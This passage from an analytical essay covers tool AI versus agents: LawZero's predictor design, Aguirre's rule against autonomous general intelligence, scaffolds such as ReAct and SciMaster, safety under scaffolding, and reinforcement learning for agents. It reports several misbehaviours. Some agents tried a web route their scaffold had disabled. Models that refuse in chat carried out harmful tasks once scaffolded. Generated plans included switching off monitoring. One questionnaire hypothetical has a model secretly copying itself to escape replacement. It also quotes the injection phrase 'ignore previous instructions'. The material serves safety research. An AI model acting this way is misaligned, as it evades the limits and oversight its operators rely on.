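If several values qualify, the scaffold chooses between them using a written rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, this rule selects 5 per cent. If no value qualifies, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. For the traffic jam, that is a forecast just under 50 per cent, which is about 30 points too low.

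This recovers much of the lost accuracy, provided the predictor can answer the conditional questions well. LawZero's overview calls getting it to do so an open problem. One idea in the 2026 paper is to set up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the training data.

The choice between self-fulfilling forecasts remains, and it is hard to make neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means the less confident forecast, the rule would choose a 90 per cent forecast of the bank's failure over a 5 per cent one, because 90 is further from certainty, and the bank would probably fail. A rule that weighs harm does better here, but it gives the scaffold a goal. LawZero's arrangement has the advantage of putting that goal in code that people can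 read. However, someone with access to the code could replace the rule with one that selects whichever forecast helps their own party win an election.

### Aguirre's rule against the combination

Aguirre places less weight on how developers train a system and more on what the law lets them build. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the risk is worst when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act without close supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it performs them. He reads AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence, as "autonomous general intelligence" to stress the combination.

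His division splits the "intelligence" pillar of Bengio's group into breadth and skill, and combines the other two pillars, the power to act and the pursuit of goals, under "autonomy". This makes it better suited to sorting products than to explaining where goals come from. A regulator can check whether a system operates without supervision more easily than whether its weights contain a preference.

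Aguirre wants developers to stop short of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, but he would still allow many other kinds of AI. He would let a program that predicts the shapes of proteins be extremely capable because it is narrow and does nothing by itself. A self-driving car acts without supervision, but only on the road. A general assistant can help with many kinds of work while people make the decisions. He wants developers to pursue such tools, with safety requirements that rise with the risk.

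Calling a system a tool wouldn't be enough to satisfy this rule. A very intelligent and general system that waits for questions lacks only autonomy, which a loop supplies. Aguirre therefore proposes limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems, whatever developers call them. He also proposes strict liability for the riskiest combination, to give developers a financial reason to avoid it, and proofs that powerful systems stay within stated bounds.

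The main advantage of these measures over a design like the Scientist AI is that they do not depend on anyone's good intentions about a particular model. Their main weakness is that each of the three properties comes in degrees, so a regulator has to decide where to set the limits. A system just within all the limits might need very little work to exceed them.

The two proposals also conflict over computation. Bengio's group expect their predictor to become safer as it gets more computing power, but a cap based only on computation would restrict predictors as much as agents. A government could exempt predictors, but it would have to verify that each exempt system was a predictor and would stay one. That would bring back much of the reliance on labels that the cap was supposed to remove.

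### A goal-free core inside an agent

The Scientist AI is thus mainly a response to emergent agency, and its designers leave deliberate conversion to guardrails, security and law. In 2025, however, Bengio and colleagues suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, might be a good starting point for building safer agents. LawZero's researchers list safety cases for such agents among the next steps in their 2026 paper.

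Critics say an AI has to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds to be useful enough to compete. For scientific research, the group's first answer is that the system can propose informative experiments for people to carry out. For other work, the 2026 paper proposes that a scaffold take the actions while the predictor only answers the scaffold's questions.

Defence is another reason to develop agents. According to the 2025 paper, others may build dangerous agents whatever LawZero does, possibly by converting a non-agentic system, and treaties would reduce this risk but not remove it. A safe and very capable agent might then be necessary to protect people. So the possibility of conversion, which critics use as an argument against tool AI, also gives its proponents a reason to develop agents themselves.

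An agent built from a tool AI could be safer if the model at its core has no goals. Training an agent by reinforcement learning may put some of its goals in the weights, where nobody can read them. If the core model has no goals, the agent's only goal is the one specified in the scaffold, which an auditor can read, change or delete.

The core could also give a more trustworthy assessment of the agent's plans. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server, and the core suggests deleting the old backups. Before acting, the scaffold has the core estimate the probability that the company will need those backups. A core with the goal of completing the task might understate that probability. A predictor trained as LawZero intends would have no such goal, so its estimate could be wrong but would not be biased in favour of the plan. If the estimate is 30 per cent, the scaffold can stop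 and ask a person.

Contextualization might also help against instructions that outsiders plant in the material an agent reads. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the core would receive them as a record of what the page contains, rather than as a command to obey. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give only partial protection, since an attacker could still corrupt the training data or the rewriting step.

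The converted system is still not safe by default. An honest answer about how to reach a goal may include harmful steps, such as switching off a monitoring program that would get in the way. The 2025 paper acknowledges that dangerous intermediate goals could re-emerge when people ask the system for plans, even though nothing in its training rewarded them. The check on the backups works only if whoever builds the agent includes it and acts on the result. A careful company would probably do both, but someone who wants an agent for a cyberattack could leave the check out and use the same core to plan the attack.

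The benefits also depend on leaving the core unchanged. An owner who finds the agent too weak might train it further on the results of its own actions. According to the 2026 paper, this would bring back the pressure towards preferred outcomes that the design excludes. The agent might become more capable, but its owner could no longer assume that the system's only goals were those written in the scaffold.

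## What a prompt or scaffold adds

The easiest way to turn a model into an agent is to change its prompt and the program around it, without changing its weights. Anyone who can send the model questions can try this, so it matters how capable the resulting agent is. Early attempts produced poor agents. Recent ones are far better, but the underlying models have improved too, and many comparisons don't separate the effect of better models from that of better prompts and scaffolds.

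### ReAct and AutoGPT

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a prompt that makes a language model alternate between reasoning in writing and taking actions. Earlier prompts had mostly got a model to do one or the other. ReAct combines them by treating a written thought as one more kind of action. In the paper's notation, a larger set of actions Â replaces the original set A:

```
Â = A ∪ L
```

L is the space of language, so it contains any thought the model can write down. An action from A, such as opening a web page, returns an observation. A thought from L has no effect on the outside world, but it is added to the record that the model reads before choosing its next step. For example, a model that has to find a museum's Sunday opening hours might open the museum's website, note that the page covers only the summer, and then search for a winter timetable.

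Such a prompt is easy to write. A person works through a few examples by hand, typing a thought next to each action, and the model continues in the same style. However, the ReAct paper also reports that prompting alone gave limited support for reasoning and acting, and that initial fine-tuning suggested further gains were possible.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the usual explanation for ReAct's success. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than on mixing thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could affect performance. If this is right, much of an early agent's competence came from the person who wrote the examples, and the agent would struggle with a task for which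 nobody had written a similar example.

AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, did not use such tailored examples. The user gave GPT-4 a role and a few goals, such as researching a market and writing a report. The program prompted the model for a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, then ran the command, saved the result and prompted it again. It could wait for the user's approval at each step or run unattended. AutoGPT closely resembled the master program that Tallinn had described in 2011, and it turned a chatbot's model into an agent. But the agent often stalled. It repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished, or kept adding subtasks without completing any.

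### How errors add up

Small error rates probably explain much of this. If mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, the earlier formula for a loop's chance of success gives these results:

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost none | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost none | 69 |
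| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Someone who asks single questions would hardly notice an improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent. In a loop, the same improvement raises the success rate on a hundred-step task from 37 to 90 per cent. Developers who only want to make a tool more accurate therefore also make it a better component for an agent.

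A scaffold can achieve the same effect by catching mistakes. If it detects and undoes a share c of them, the error rate that remains is

```
(1 − p) × (1 − c)
```

where p is the reliability per step. With p at 99 per cent and c at 90 per cent, one step in a thousand still goes wrong, and a hundred-step task again succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This is much easier in work that comes with tests, like the repair of the averaging function, than in writing a business plan.

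*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites research in which language models made errors more often when their earlier responses contained errors. A loop puts those responses back into every prompt, so one error can make all the later steps less reliable.

### SciMaster

In *SciMaster*, Chai, Tang and colleagues (2025) turned DeepSeek-R1 into an agent without further training. R1 is an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The researchers call such models "inherently non-agentic" and say that ordinary prompts could not reliably make R1 use software tools, partly because it followed instructions poorly.

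They therefore put the instructions into the model's own reasoning. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, their program inserts first-person sentences stating that the model can use outside resources and will write Python code whenever it needs them. R1 continues from these sentences as if it had written them. When it writes code between two agreed tags, the program runs the code, adds the output to the text and lets the model continue reasoning.

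In one of their examples, the model had to find the radius of the smallest circle that can hold fourteen circles of radius one. It searched the web and tried to read a specialist page. When the page failed to load, the model turned to Wikipedia without anyone telling it to. It found the value 4.328 there and looked at two more sites to confirm it before answering.

The group tested their system on the 2,518 text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. R1 answered 17.7 per cent correctly on its own and 21.1 per cent with the guiding text and tools. The final score of 32.1 per cent came from a larger arrangement in which five copies answer each question, five more correct the answers, another five rewrite them with all the answers in view, and a last copy picks the best. With only one answer at each stage, the score was 25.5 per cent.

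The guiding text and tools therefore added 3.4 points, and repeated attempts added another 11. The 3.4-point gain is less certain, because the group took the scores of other systems, including plain R1, from existing leaderboards, where the test conditions may have differed. The agent does not seem to have needed an elaborate set of tools. On a separate set of 172 biology questions, the single agent with its two web tools beat a system with more than 500 expert tools.

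Calling R1 "non-agentic" understates what it could already do. Reinforcement learning had trained it to work through long problems, and Chai's group only had to direct this ability towards tools. Their main test consists of exam questions, which the agent answers by looking things up and calculating, without changing anything in the world. SciMaster is good evidence that text alone can get a model to use tools, but it provides little evidence about whether the resulting agent could run a project for days.

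### One model in two harnesses

The scaffold had a larger effect in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of about $26,000, in the standard harness, which lets a model select which notes to carry forward. On the same set of games, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

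The weights were the same in both runs, so the gap of 37 points comes from what the harness kept between requests. More reasoning within each request did not close the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it acts) set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and ran about 3.7 times as fast. This is likely because the model in the standard harness had to keep repeating its earlier reasoning.

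One proposal for making a tool safer is to give it no memory between questions, and the standard reply is that someone can keep notes for it. In this test the model kept its own notes and still did much worse than with its full reasoning preserved, so withholding memory may limit a converted tool more than that reply suggests. A developer that stores the hidden reasoning on its own servers could also refuse to preserve it. The protection would only be partial, though, because the model scored 62.7 per cent without preserved reasoning, which is strong for games with no instructions.

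The comparison does not measure the effect of turning a tool into an agent, because Astra was an agent in both harnesses, choosing moves and observing their results. Neither of ARC Prize's two scores comes from a test in which a person made the moves on Astra's advice.

### Small changes to a scaffold

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed much smaller parts of a scaffold. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, which can write and run programs, and it used either GPT-5.5 or the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The baseline prompt told the agent to continue until it had completed its task. The second prompt told it to stop and report back whenever it met a problem or was unsure how to proceed.

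A short script answered each of these reports by reminding the agent of the goal and telling it to continue. Nobody read the reports, but the average score on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games still rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points.

A player who loses has to restart the level, a rule already included in the description of the games. Rodionov then had the script restart the level and used the prompt to forbid the model from doing so, and scores rose by another 2 to 11 points. Another scaffold, which Rodionov had designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3, also sorted the observations by level and attempt and made the model keep a written account of how each game worked.

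| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

None of these scaffolds supplied rules or solutions that the baseline agent lacked. The baseline agent could have organised the same information in the same way, but it did so less effectively on its own. The better scaffolds also used more computation. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised one cost nearly seven times as much as the baseline, by Rodionov's measure. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of better organisation from the benefit of working for longer.

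Stop-and-report also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but its effect on practical command-line tasks was mixed, ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. When the agent first practised on seven tutorial mazes, GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 9 points lower on the test maze, while GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort scored about 2 points higher. The weaker model apparently could not make good use of a longer record, which is what a basic loop produces.

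The study also gives a small example of how a scaffold's restrictions on an agent can be incomplete. Rodionov had switched off Codex's web search, but Codex still offered another route to the web through a separate set of apps. The agents tried to use that route in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and Rodionov discarded every block of results in which this happened.

### Models or scaffolds

Over a longer period, agents have improved by much more than any of these differences. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long.

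METR runs each model inside a scaffold, so the time horizon measures the two together. Separating their contributions would require testing GPT-4 in a recent scaffold and Opus 4.6 in an early one, but the error formula gives a rough estimate. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task, a task 200 times as long requires an error rate 200 times lower. If GPT-4's own error rate stayed the same, a scaffold would have to catch 99.5 per cent of the mistakes that had previously ruined a task. That seems very unlikely, so most of the gain presumably came from the models, including any training their developers gave them for this kind of work.

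Rodionov ran each scaffold with each model, which allows a more direct comparison. At baseline, the stronger model and higher effort settings raise the score by 62 points. The best scaffold adds between 8 and 26 points when the model and effort setting are held fixed. Rodionov also cites a study by Bandel and colleagues that tested five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. In that study, the choice of model explained more of the variation among closed-source systems than the choice of design did.

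A good scaffold can still improve results as much as a model upgrade. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 scored 71.1 per cent in the specialised scaffold, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in the baseline, but GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much. Someone with access only to an older model can therefore sometimes match a newer one by putting work into the scaffold and using more computing time.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. The specialised scaffold's advantage shrinks from 26 points with the weakest configuration to 8 with the strongest. But the strongest was already close to the maximum score, and the specialised scaffold closed about four-fifths of the remaining gap, compared with about a third for the weakest.

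The right scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite one that raised a model's success rate at the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7 to 74 per cent. Changing the scaffold around OpenAI's o1-preview raised the share of its solutions to machine-learning competitions that beat the median human from 13.6 to 59.1 per cent. In both cases people had found a procedure that suited the problem. For a general agent, the model itself would have to find one for each new task.

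ARC-AGI-3 also shows how easily people confuse gains from the model with gains from the scaffold. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra, the newer model, led by 55 points when both used the standard harness, a very large gain from the model alone. Yet Sol reached 89.6 per cent in Rodionov's baseline scaffold. It was tested there on the public games, which may be easier or more familiar to the model than those ARC Prize used, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. Still, a low score in one harness is weak evidence that a model would make a poor agent in another.

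### Whether safe behaviour carries over

Conversion would be less worrying if an agent refused whatever the chatbot with the same weights refuses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this in a limited way on six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The questions measured social bias, truthfulness, a tendency to agree with the user's opinions, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered both directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

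One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy could then revise. The third, known as map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered each part in a separate call, and combined the results.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of the direct answers counted as safe. The ReAct loop and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

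Much of that drop may have come from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split the questions up. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller experiment with five models, four recovered 40 to 91 per cent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Even without any splitting, changing the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended shifted the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

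The averages also hide large differences between models. On the questions about agreeing with users, map-reduce cut Opus 4.6's share of independent answers from 49 to 32 per cent but raised Llama 4's from 11 to 30. The same scaffold lowered Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests from 94 to 83 per cent. A safety test of one model in one scaffold is therefore a poor guide to other combinations.

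In the ReAct experiment, the model gave similar answers to the same questions inside a simple loop, which is reassuring only about a very mild kind of conversion. The loop offered a calculator, a text search within the question and a scratchpad, and the model used one of these in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. In the rest, it answered once and the loop ended. The model had no way to delete a file or send a message, so the experiment doesn't show how it would act if it could do damage.

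Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that researchers cannot infer how a model would behave as an agent from its answers to a questionnaire. In their example, a model reads in a short questionnaire item that its company will replace it tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead have to find the news of its replacement in a jumble of chat messages, emails, policy documents and file listings. Nobody would point out the moral choice or offer it two options. It would act through many small commands, each of which might look harmless, and would adjust to the result of each one.

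Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report no experiments of their own, but they cite several. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out in an agent scaffold, without any special trick to get round their training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a model that had learned harmful behaviour. The training corrected the behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say the typical size of the gap between chat and agentic behaviour is still unknown.

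These findings are compatible with Gringras's, because his ReAct loop put a familiar kind of question inside a scaffold, whereas the other experiments gave models a task and the means to do it. The change from talking about an action to performing it may matter a great deal, and much more than the loop itself. If so, a developer cannot rely on a chatbot to keep refusing the same requests once it is turned into an agent.

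A scaffold can also make a model safer, but only if the person building it wants a safe agent. Gringras cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who searched automatically for safer arrangements of several agents and reported an improvement of 79.4 per cent.

### What the models had already learned

Nearly all the models in these experiments had been trained on accounts of people acting, such as bug reports and stories in which people try something, see what happens and try again. These accounts give a model many examples to follow when a scaffold prompts it for the next step. Most of the recent models had also been trained to use tools. The "fixed weights" in these studies were therefore weights that developers had already adapted, to some degree, for agent work.

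This makes it hard to apply the results to a system that its developers deliberately kept as a tool. GPT-4 in AutoGPT and R1 in SciMaster had less training of this kind than the latest models. GPT-4 often stalled, and R1 gained only a few points from tools before SciMaster added repeated attempts. This may be because a scaffold adds little without suitable training, or because both models were weaker in general.

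A predictor like the one LawZero proposes might do better or worse in a loop than these models. It would have learned what people do and what tends to follow, so a scaffold could use it to estimate which of several commands was most likely to succeed. Well-calibrated estimates might even make it better than a chatbot at avoiding mistakes. But the scaffold would need some way to produce the candidate commands, and the predictor's training would not have rewarded it for keeping a long task on course. Researchers could test this by putting such a predictor and an equally large model trained to use tools in the same loop, giving them the same long tasks and the same amount of computation, and comparing how far each one gets.

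## How much further training a capable agent needs

Someone who has a model's weights can change the weights as well as the program around the model. The usual methods are fine-tuning on records of agents at work and reinforcement learning on tasks. Several studies report good results with very little data or money, but their figures usually leave out the data and money that went into the starting model.

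### Learning from transcripts

A transcript of a task contains the request, the agent's reasoning, each command, and its output. Like pre-training, fine-tuning on transcripts adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded text more probable. Trainers often don't train the model to predict the tools' outputs, so that it learns to write commands but not to invent their results. The model also learns the format a scaffold expects, when to look something up instead of guessing, and, if the transcripts contain errors, what to try after an error message.

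The weakness of this method is that the model trains only on situations the expert got into. If the expert never mistypes a file name, the model gets no example of how to recover from that mistake. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 200 expert search transcripts. They tested both models on 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 and the fine-tuned one solved 73.

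### Practice on whole tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself. A common method, GRPO, has it make a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

```
A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Then A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. Training makes everything the model did in the successful attempts more likely and everything it did in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore often fine-tune the model on transcripts first, so that it succeeds at least occasionally.

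Because the reward depends only on the final result, training on a successful attempt can reinforce a wrong command along with the model's repair of it. This may explain a finding by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared the next actions of a model with 4 billion parameters in identical situations before and after reinforcement learning, and inserted wrong actions to see how well each version recovered.

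| | Programming tasks | FrozenLake, a grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, immediately after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Original model's success rate after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success rate after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In the error formula for scaffolds, reinforcement learning thus raised the share of mistakes that the agent undoes, while its reliability per step stayed level or fell slightly. The trained model's advantage also came mainly late in a task. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better. They warn that this makes such agents risky for irreversible work, such as moving money or changing a database.

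Models can learn some of this self-correction without any transcripts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after about 8,000 steps.

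### Seventy-eight examples

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that agents need little training. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 transcripts of software development and research. This raised the model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. The same training raised the score of the smaller GLM-4.5-Air from 17.0 to 34.3 per cent. The quality of the transcripts evidently matters a great deal, since fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 10,000 transcripts from another collection raised its score only to 47.8 per cent, and fine-tuning it on 260 from a third collection lowered its score to 29.2 per cent.

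The 78 transcripts average 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total, so the training set was larger than it may sound. Four doctoral students produced the transcripts by working with GPT-5 on each task until it succeeded, so GLM-4.5 was learning from an agent that OpenAI had already trained. GLM-4.5's developers had also built it for agent work as well as reasoning and coding, and Xiao and colleagues cite its 90.6 per cent success rate at calling tools. Their experiment therefore improved an existing agent and provides little evidence about turning a tool into one.

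Some of the headline figures are also misleading. The paper at one point gives the lead over the model trained on 10,000 transcripts as 53.7 percentage points, but this is the relative improvement, and the gap is 25.7 points. It also reports an average of 57.2 per cent over a wider range of tests, against 43.0 for the original GLM-4.5. That average includes the AgencyBench results, and the individual scores in the paper average 54.0, not 57.2. On the seven other tests, fine-tuning raised the average only from 42.1 to 45.6 per cent. When the models took these seven tests without the tool environment, the reported averages were 48.7 per cent before fine-tuning and 50.0 after.

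The large gain is therefore specific to AgencyBench, whose tasks are close to the training material. One example of a user request in the paper is a five-stage project to build the board game Gomoku, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is also to build a Gomoku game. If that project was among the 78 training transcripts, the benchmark score partly reflects practice on the same task. A more informative experiment would take a model with no agent training, fine-tune it on the same transcripts, and test it on unrelated work.

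### What post-training costs

DeepSeek reported that turning its general model, V3, into the reasoning model R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, preparing data for fine-tuning took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to a passage from its technical report quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), so the additional training took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3 had. The R1 total leaves out salaries and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

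The extra 5 per cent improved some abilities much more than others:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |

DeepSeek attributed the small gain on real software to a lack of suitable training data for reinforcement learning. R1 also used tools reliably only with the sentences that SciMaster inserted. So although R1's cost is good evidence that a strong predictor can be turned into a reasoning model cheaply, R1 was still a poor agent by later standards.

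Training a narrow agent can cost even less. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent built from a 9-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning on 12,800 attempts at search questions took another 1,536. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a research agent for about $1,700 that matched the average score of DR Tulu, an earlier agent that cost over $30,000 to train. Most of the saving came from a more detailed marking scheme, which let the model reach that score in 140 training steps instead of 1,900. The cost of training an agent to a given level of skill can therefore fall quickly without any change in hardware.

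### Steering a base model

These low costs would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly taught a model to use abilities it already had. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this idea on mathematics problems in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They ran a pre-trained "base" model alongside a version that other developers had trained to reason, and let the base model write the answer.

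Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, a classifier identified what kind of step the trained model was taking, such as checking an intermediate result. The program then added a matching set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the base model's internal activity. Each pair of models had only 5 to 15 such vectors. In pairs where the trained model had been trained purely by reinforcement learning, the base model needed steering on 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

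Across four of these pairs, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the trained model's advantage. In the largest pair, the base model solved 61.1 per cent of problems on the MATH500 test, the steered model 81.8 and the trained model 95.8. Steering recovered far less for models trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. The paper reports 11 per cent for these models, although its detailed results average between 8 and 9. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation can add new ones.

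Steering of this kind still depends on training, because the trained model has to run throughout to determine when to steer. The base model may also lack more than timing. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a steering vector taken from a base model made a reasoning model backtrack, meaning go back and reconsider, but did not do so in the base model. The base model therefore contained something relevant to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack.

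### Old abilities or new ones

Researchers have mostly argued about this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model with a 1 per cent chance on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of about 92 per cent. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a correct one:

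```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four attempts is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for large k roughly shows which problems the model can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning raised the first of these and lowered the second. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on a held-out set of difficult mathematics problems:

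| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On an easier test, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked this way. A distilled model, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

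The evidence from longer training is mixed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) examines ProRL, a model given unusually long reinforcement learning. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its base model. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent.

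Two 2026 papers attribute the lost problems to a fault in how people train models rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds the right one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts become solvable during ordinary training, but others become unsolvable, which hides the gain. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks.

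There is also evidence that models learn to combine skills. In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines several given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that what models learned from reinforcement learning on this game carried over to larger sets of numbers and to new arrangements of the calculation. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems joined in pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 58 to 78 per cent. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero in most settings where problems required a kind of solution absent from the training problems.

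### Why long tasks are different

Nearly all these results concern mathematics, where a model writes one answer and stops. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might take a model past the limit they found. Zhai and colleagues tested this with search questions. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on the same 200 problems as the fine-tuned model. It solved 81 of the 100 two-search questions, compared with 77 for the original model. It solved five that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved.

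That difference is too small to prove much. If each of the six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22 per cent of the time. The contrast with imitation is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model could not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Zhu and colleagues provide broader support from four sets of interactive tasks, where their trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts increased, though only when each attempt allowed enough turns.

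Their explanation is that the base model might have chosen most of the trained agent's individual actions too, but was very unlikely to produce a whole successful sequence of them. Suppose a base model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake. It completes a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is under 1 per cent. If training teaches it to undo nine mistakes in ten, its effective reliability rises to 99 per cent per step and it completes the task 37 per cent of the time.

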